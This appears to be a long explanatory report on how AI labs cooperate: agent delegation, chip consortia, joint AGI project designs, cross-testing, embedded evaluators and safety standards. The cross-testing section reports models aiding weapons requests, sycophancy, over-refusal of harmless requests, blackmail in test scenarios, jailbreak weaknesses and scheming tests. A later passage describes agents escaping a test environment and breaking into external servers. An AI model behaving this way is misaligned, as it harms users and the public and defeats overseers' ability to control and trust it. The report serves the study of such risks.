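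How much trust or supervision a delegated task needs depends on how easily the delegator can check the result. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, so the delegator doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that delegating it requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision.

The security test in the example falls between these extremes. The lab's own records would show that its model received 200 requests, but not whether the company marked the answers correctly. If the company agreed, a second evaluator could re-mark 20 answers chosen at random. If 20 of the 200 marks were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time.

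Checks like this require a record of how the agent reached its answer, and A2A does not supply one automatically. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, describe using A2A to connect parts of an internal assistant. They found that it didn't carry the identity of the person who had asked, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. They would still choose A2A over writing a separate connection for each agent.

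Experiments on groups of agents show why checking matters. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues ran popular open-source systems in which several agents divide a task, such as writing a program. The systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the system and the test. About a third of the problems the researchers classified were between agents, as when one withheld information or ignored another's advice. About a fifth came from checking the work badly or stopping too early.

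Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared groups of agents with single agents. On financial analysis, which divides into independent parts, a group with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, so today's failure rates are probably lower. But a single team set up all the agents in each system, whereas agents from two companies can't inspect each other and may have conflicting goals.

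A delegator also has to limit what the other agent may do. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or emailing a customer, than on drafts that a person will read first. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that ties a particular agent to the person responsible for it. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she can cancel this permission early if the agent misbehaves. The lab's key for 200 requests is a simpler limit of the same kind.

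Such limits work only if each side knows which agent it is dealing with. The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, verifies agents through the system of names and certificates that websites already use. Eleven organisations supported it, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but this becomes impractical if agents make thousands of calls an hour.

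Responsibility is harder to settle. At a conference in Tokyo in September 2026, Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation asked the audience to imagine an agent that refunded a customer $4,800 instead of $48. The order record correctly gave the amount as 4,800 cents, but the model left out the unit when it called the refund tool. Jones asked whether the team, the runtime software, the model, or the tools and data were to blame, and the most common answer was the team. She replied that the model had made the mistake but the team had to answer for it. The Japanese technology site @IT reported the exchange in *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*.

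Responsibility for a mistake is easy to assign when one company runs every agent. If one company's agent tells another company's agent to pay the wrong amount, and it does, each company could blame the other. Neither protocol determines who bears the loss, so the companies would have to settle that in a contract. Responsibility is even harder to assign in longer chains, where the second agent may pass part of the task to a third. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule, so a misunderstanding at the start can pass through the whole chain. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person before continuing.

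### Use and development

Both protocols divide work among finished models, and affect how models are developed only indirectly. An agent can send another lab's agent a question, a file or a program to test, but the two models remain separate, and neither learns from the exchange unless somebody later trains it on the results. Two labs that connected all their agents through A2A would still each pay for their own pretraining run.

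Developing a model includes writing code, preparing data and running evaluations, and agents can do all three for an outside client. A lab could therefore buy more of this work from other organisations' agents, much as it now buys data labelling from contractors. It would be less free to buy from its closest rivals, because their contracts often forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones.

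## Pooled laboratories and research consortia

Companies that won't sell research to their closest rivals may still share a laboratory with them through a consortium, a body that several organisations fund and govern together to do research or production. American chip and computer makers set up two large consortia in the 1980s, when Japanese competitors were taking their customers.

### SEMATECH

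In 1987, 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH (semiconductor manufacturing technology). The companies were good at designing chips but worse than Japanese firms at making them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American firms got 80 to 90 per cent of their silicon wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese firms managed 98 per cent.

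Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe the terms of SEMATECH membership. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. The US Department of Defense roughly matched the total, which gave SEMATECH about $200 million a year. The limits favoured large firms, since a company with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 per cent and one with sales of $20 million paid 5 per cent. About 220 of the 400 technical staff at the laboratory in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies for between 6 and 30 months. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and members remained free to do their own research.

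SEMATECH's founders planned to run joint production lines for memory chips, using technology from IBM and AT&T. Moore said that these lines achieved little, partly because some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. Members also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. They didn't trust each other much either. In a National Academies publication, William Spencer, a former head of SEMATECH, recalls an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet".

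SEMATECH then turned to the suppliers of chip-making machines. It spent under $30 million on projects with them in 1989 and about $130 million in 1991, more than half of its budget. All the members needed such machines, so they could gain from better ones without revealing how they made their own chips. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, judged the new aims more modest but found that they had produced significant results.

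The change also led LSI Logic, Micron and Harris to leave SEMATECH in 1992 and 1993. They complained that it now gave cash to toolmakers instead of developing ways to make more advanced chips. SEMATECH also had to cut back members' privileges. At first, toolmakers had to wait a year before selling non-members any machines they had developed with SEMATECH's help. Toolmakers and non-members objected so strongly that SEMATECH suspended the rule in 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

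SEMATECH could have reduced its members' research spending by letting them share results and so learn as much for less money, or increased it by committing them to research that also helped their competitors. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members in a sample of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's usual spending and for changes across the industry. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction was about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the research spending of all the firms in the sample.

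*SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang, casts doubt on this estimate. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that two sets of figures in the published table had been swapped, and that one effect listed as 1.04 percentage points was really 0.01. The original sample included only six of the 14 members, and 12 of its 71 firms were not directly involved in making chips. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, the results still suggested that members had spent somewhat less, but the margins of error were very wide.

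Flamm and Wang also questioned whether a fall in research spending would prove that firms were avoiding duplication, since firms that plan research together may also cut it when little of it leaks to competitors, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. They found the members' own behaviour more convincing. After federal funding ended in 1996, having totalled about $850 million, the remaining members paid more than they had before. SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies and lasted until 2015.

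SEMATECH was only part of the reason American chip makers regained their lead over Japan in the 1990s. The dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards processors, in which American firms were stronger.

### MCC and CERN

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was older than SEMATECH and had longer-range aims. Ten American companies founded it in 1982, fearing a Japanese plan to build a computer that would imitate human thought. It housed Lenat's Cyc project for the project's first decade. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, each founder paid $500,000 to join and then subscribed to the research programmes it wanted. Members received only the results of the programmes they had funded, as Cassiman (1998) explains in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*.

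MCC's founders expected members to lend it researchers, who would later take what they had learned back to their companies. The members kept their best people, so MCC's first head, Bob Inman, hired 90 per cent of the researchers from elsewhere. These researchers were good but had few contacts in the companies that paid them. MCC sent out reports that hardly anyone read. When a member sent someone to look at the work, it often chose one of its own researchers, who was competing with MCC for the same budget. A Honeywell vice-president complained that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it.

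Members then demanded quicker results, and the researchers began to leave. Cassiman reports that annual staff turnover rose from 3 per cent under Inman to 20 per cent under his successor, and reached 30 per cent in 1990. He argues that having many members had at first helped MCC to recruit. When 20 companies share the benefit of supervising a laboratory, each has little reason to do much of it, so the researchers are freer than they would be inside one company. They lost this freedom when the companies put division managers in charge of dealing with MCC, because these managers knew what they wanted and intervened more.

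MCC also let researchers start their own companies to develop work that no member wanted. One of these companies sold software for moving data between databases and made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales. But members felt neglected, because they had paid for research they could use. MCC's annual revenue fell from a high of $70 million to about $40 million, and it closed in 2000. Members sometimes left much sooner. *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture*, in The Scientist, reported that NCR and five other founders of the superconductivity programme had left it after little more than a year.

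CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has kept its members far longer. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have had little to gain by keeping discoveries from each other. A few have left over the cost, including Spain, which withdrew in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

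A joint AI laboratory would cost as much as CERN, but its results would be as commercially valuable as those SEMATECH's members kept from each other. It would therefore need stricter rules than CERN's about who controls the work and who may use the results.

### Four designs for AI

A "CERN for AI" would be an international laboratory that governments fund and run together. Some proposals would include only Western allies, while others would be open to the whole world. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a stricter institution, which would be the only one in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI.

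Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes Intelsat as its model. Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network, and its members voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather keep development in companies and spread the ownership of their shares.

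| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Forethought's design | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Allied governments, or all governments | Governments that sign the treaty | Nine founding countries, then other countries and large companies | Anyone who can buy shares |
| Who decides | Member governments | Member governments | Countries, with votes in proportion to their shares | Company boards and shareholders, within the host country's laws |
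| Who gets the results | Everyone, if it publishes as CERN does | Signatories share the benefits | The project owns the models and shareholders take most of the profit | The company owns the models and shareholders take the profit |
| What happens to outsiders | They can compete unless a separate treaty forbids it | They may not train models above a fixed size | They must stop frontier training or lose all trade in AI | They can buy shares or compete, unless governments choose to favour one company |

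MAGIC would bring leading researchers together in a single secure facility. Governments would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing and monitor chips to enforce the ban. Companies could still build smaller, specialised systems. *Taking control* (2023) also proposes security clearances, an isolated computer network, and a rule allowing new developments only once world leaders and AI experts have judged them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues describe what the institution would do, but leave open how to persuade governments to create it.

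Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a more specific design, though it calls the design tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. They would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. Members would need permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4.

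The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had stopped frontier training and had not attacked members. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

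The founders' agreement is the more important of these two conditions, because companies can buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Forethought's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes and not the founders' agreement, so one country could end up making every major decision.

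The design also has physical safeguards against a takeover by the United States. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

Under Bostrom's plan, people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy shares in an AI company, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The plan needs no new international body. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, but could still block a dangerous product. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, the host government could restrict competitors' access to chips and let the company buy those competitors.

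He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, its ownership would score 0.96. He estimates that world share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and the comparison covers ownership better than control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. In one of his examples, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If the founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

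### One project or several

The main argument for a single project is that it wouldn't have to race. If its researchers found something alarming, they could stop for months without a competitor overtaking them. Forethought thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable while AI was rapidly improving itself.

Bostrom points out that other laboratories could keep operating after a joint one is founded. He doubts that any joint laboratory governments would now accept could get far enough ahead to ignore its competitors. Any reduction in competitive pressure would therefore come mostly from a ban on other frontier projects, which governments could in principle agree on without a joint laboratory. The laboratory would mainly help by giving countries something in return for stopping their own projects. A government might sign more readily if it got a share of the profits and some say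 over the technology.

A single project would also avoid paying for the same training run several times. But the saving at SEMATECH was modest even on Irwin and Klenow's figures, and a monopoly has no competitors to learn better methods from. MCC wrote 70 per cent of its chip-design programs in LISP, a programming language it expected to become standard. None of its members adopted LISP, and other companies produced better design tools before MCC could recover. The members had alternatives because other organisations were working on the same problem. A project with a legal monopoly could contract two teams to try different methods, but it would then lose some of the saving.

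People disagree more about security. A single project would have fewer copies of the most dangerous models to protect, and governments could impose stricter rules than companies do. But a thief who got in would get the world's most advanced work. Bostrom expects a global laboratory to have particular trouble keeping secrets, because its staff might come from nearly 200 countries and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN can accept that risk because it publishes its physics anyway. Forethought expects its coalition to be more secure than private companies but possibly less secure than a project run by the United States alone.

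Whoever controlled the only advanced AI project might become too powerful for anyone to restrain. Secrecy would increase this risk. Bostrom notes that Vice-President Harry Truman did not learn of the atomic bomb project until after President Roosevelt died. Forethought replies that a coalition is safer than a single country because each member has reason to fear the others and will insist on checks, but it still lists concentrated power among its main doubts about the plan.

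Shared control of the off switch is one such check, but it creates a new weakness if any one country can use the switch alone. Bostrom suggests giving each country a cryptographic key for sending regular messages to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could shut the centres down by staying silent, but five could not. The host country might still try to replace the hardware that checks the messages, so the others would need a way to inspect it.

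A joint project might also be slow. SEMATECH spent its first years working out what to do, even though its members were all companies in one industry and one country. Forethought hopes to avoid this by hiring an existing lab and giving the United States enough votes to settle routine matters. Money may be harder to arrange, since Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, 5,000 times SEMATECH's annual budget. For people who think AI is advancing too quickly, a slow joint project is an advantage only if everyone else developing AI is also slow.

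The plan's success may therefore depend on how the countries left out respond. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own network, Intersputnik, in response to Intelsat. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so its plan invites China to join later and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. China would join a project in which its main rival held 52 per cent. If it refused and continued frontier training, it would lose all trade in AI with members. It could also realistically rely on its own labs, such as Moonshot, instead of joining.

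Bostrom expects America's rivals to run their own projects under any of these designs. He thinks owning shares would make them somewhat less desperate to win, and that influential people who had invested their own money would oppose sabotage. He accepts that China might close its own projects to join an intergovernmental one, but not to invest in an American company, even if China could buy as many shares as anyone else.

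### Public projects in 2026

In June 2025, Bostrom knew of no government or international body that was running a frontier AI project. The known joint projects with public funding are much smaller or have a different purpose. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 80 times as much. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, is building open models for European languages on a budget of about €37 million. The European Commission's RAISE pilot, which supporters have compared to CERN, pools computing, data and researchers to apply AI in science.

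No frontier lab has given up its own programme to join a public one, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take part in public projects that let them keep their own programmes. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including all three companies, for its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research using the national laboratories' computers and data.

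## How labs divide the work of testing models for danger

Labs can share the work of testing models for danger without giving up their own research programmes. In cross-testing, one lab tests another lab's model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The tester can use the same access as a paying customer, and its report may be as simple as "your model explains how to make a bomb if its instructions encourage it to". The developer can fix the fault, and a competitor who reads the report learns almost nothing about training a better model. By contrast, a new training method is worth most to a lab while nobody else has it.

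A second lab may also find faults that the first one missed, because labs tend to design tests around the problems of their own models. If a lab's tests catch 70 of the 100 faults in its model, and a rival's independent tests also catch 70 per cent, together they catch about 91, but the rival's tests add nothing if they miss the same 30 faults.

Some results are more sensitive. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack also shows how well it can program, which its developer may not want a competitor to know before release. A working method for getting past safeguards is risky to share with anyone, because it might leak.

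### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tried cross-testing in the summer of 2025. They wanted to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Each ran its in-house tests on the other's released models through the public API, and both published their results on 27 August. They switched off some external filters that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models themselves, without all the protections in products such as ChatGPT.

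*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For the main test, the team wrote 250 short descriptions of situations, and a version of Claude played the user and filled in the details. Another copy of Claude scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, usually without any indication of which model it was judging.

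The most serious findings were about misuse. When their instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs and bombs, planning terrorist attacks and writing spyware. Some requests took several attempts or a flimsy excuse, but most worked straight away. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. On most of the tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. Every model except o3 had problems with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

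However, o3 refused harmless requests more often than the others, in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In separate scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, o3 used it in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, it put a password in the model's instructions and tried to make the model reveal it. Both Claude models kept the password secret every time, as did o3. The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense, such as a question about how people used to promote racism.

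Without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions. OpenAI's o3 answered far more often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would scheme, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. On average, the two companies' models behaved almost the same.

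These scores are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. The software couldn't run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, and Anthropic had no access to the other models' private reasoning. When the team used a second automated investigator, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

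OpenAI had similar trouble with its main jailbreak test, which asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each. An automatic marker scored the answers. When OpenAI staff read many of the supposed failures, they concluded that marking errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

The exercise produced only modest evidence of blind spots. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it valued the tests on less familiar subjects, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press. Both companies tested only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so the tests could lead to repairs but couldn't prevent a dangerous release.

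OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standard tools for the next round. But Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. They thought publishing tests for everyone to use would reach more developers.

### The agreement that stalled

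In 2026, lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a binding agreement to test each other's models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

Reports conflict on what happened next. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the agreement as still under negotiation. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan's account is second-hand, but it fits the headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared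 Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which refers to the talks in the past tense. Neither company had announced a signed agreement by early December, so the deal appears to have lapsed.

By September the companies had a stronger reason to want outside checks. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Elon Musk : les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"*, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that it had seen signs of unusual activity in May.

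Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wants a version of cross-testing that could catch such problems earlier. Each company would let its competitors run their own tests on a model before release, especially for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons. The competitors could publish any problem the developer failed to fix, and governments would step in only if a company ignored serious warnings. Musk would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies. He said in September that his rivals had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He also admitted that nobody could force China to take part.

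A lab might support cross-testing in principle and still refuse to sign an agreement. Ehsan points out that testing would show a competitor where the lab's model is weakest, and that the competitor could train its own model on the answers (distillation). These risks would have been fairly small under the OpenAI and Anthropic deal, because it covered commercial models, which any customer can question. They would be much larger under Musk's plan, which covers models that nobody outside the lab has seen.

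Liability is a harder problem. If a lab releases a model after a rival has warned about it, the warning is written evidence that the lab knew of the danger. This would give labs a strong reason to take warnings seriously, but also a reason not to join cross-testing, since the first to join would take on a legal risk that the others avoid. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing would have to be compulsory. Labs could also agree that nobody is bound until everyone has signed, as with the windfall clause. Under any version, somebody would have to judge whether a rival's warnings were honest, because the rival benefits when a launch is late.

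### Warning each other about dangers

Labs can also test their own models and tell each other what they find, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023 (AIwire, *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

In March 2025 all the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. A warning about a jailbreak helps other labs because their models may have the same weakness.

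The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* covers the first year of its system for exchanging information about risks such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Outsiders still can't tell how many warnings the members have exchanged, or whether any warning has led a lab to change or delay a model. In May 2026 the Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies were still holding back information, perhaps partly because of competition law.

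Members also have to decide how widely to share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary three-tier scheme for biological safety tests, which separates what should be public from what should go to a narrower audience. Full publication would help outside researchers check a lab's conclusions, but it might also direct would-be attackers to useful information.

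Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, divides a different kind of testing, the search for security flaws in software. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding these flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, including its competitor Google, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that had gone to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 per cent of these were marked as fixed. A model can look for flaws in thousands of programs at once, but each program's maintainers still have to check the report and change the code.

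The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House had given a similar assessment two days earlier.

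Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to coordinate. If one had published its methods, attackers could have used them, and even a partial account might have helped someone work out what the other was withholding. Because the two companies made their discoveries separately, another lab is more likely to find something similar, so secrecy can only help temporarily. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

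The public has to rely on the companies and governments to assess the danger, because independent researchers can't check methods they haven't seen. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the labs

A lab can show an outside evaluator things that it would never show a competitor. Some outside evaluators are embedded, meaning they have access to a lab's systems and staff similar to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR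 employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge. METR is at the third level, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the second level. It can publicly disagree with a redaction but can't reveal what Anthropic removed.

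OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives each evaluator what it needs for a particular assessment, which may include source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with the researchers responsible.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices |
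| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after post-training |
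| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training, to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults |

SecureBio is at Anthropic's first level. OpenAI's four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

These arrangements address some weaknesses of the 2025 exercise. Apollo can study models before release, and METR can examine a training run as well as the finished model. METR also works inside both companies, so it could use what it learns about testing at one to improve testing at the other without passing on trade secrets. But if both companies relied too heavily on METR, they would both miss the problems it misses.

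The main doubt is whether evaluators are independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

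*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, along with limits on the pace of development. For now, companies have made only voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. The companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Kumari noted in November in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

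### Who would write the tests

Outside evaluators need to know what counts as a good test and which results are alarming. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body to settle such questions. It would be a public-private partnership or an industry body under federal oversight, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms belong to and a government agency supervises. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in talks since then.

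Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed the talks in Washington on 15 September. He gave few details but said the companies didn't need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to create their own standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Hassabis's proposal had included federal supervision.

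Smaller companies have reason to worry about who would control such a body. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Ehsan adds that large companies can afford the fixed cost of testing more easily than small ones, and that two dominant labs certifying each other might raise barriers to new competitors without making models much safer. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, describe the two labs' alliance over the government's evaluation framework as self-preservation.

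Responding to concerns about industry-led standards, Lehane said the standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. OpenAI has also called for international standards for reporting incidents, judging safeguards and measuring how far AI is automating AI research. It said these shouldn't automatically become licences or compulsory approvals, and that each government should decide how to use them.

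Lehane's reply would be more convincing if mandatory safeguards were close. In September, Claims Journal reported that Congress had a slim chance of passing any of the proposed AI laws by the end of the year, and President Trump strongly opposed new limits. The voluntary standards could therefore be the only common ones for some time. Customers and insurers might come to expect them, and a small lab would then have to meet them whether or not it had helped write them.

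A standards body could reduce this problem by giving smaller labs a vote and dividing the cost of testing among labs according to their size. Common tests could also save small labs the money they would spend designing their own. But some tests would have to stay secret, because labs might train their models on published ones. If the three largest labs held the secret tests, they would know the questions that other labs' models had to answer to pass.

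## Promises to assist a rival or to slow down together

Testing models for danger helps only if labs act on the results. A lab that finds its model dangerous can stop work on it, but its competitors may carry on and overtake it. To avoid this, a lab could promise in advance to help a careful rival that gets ahead, or several labs could promise to slow down together.

### OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

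In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

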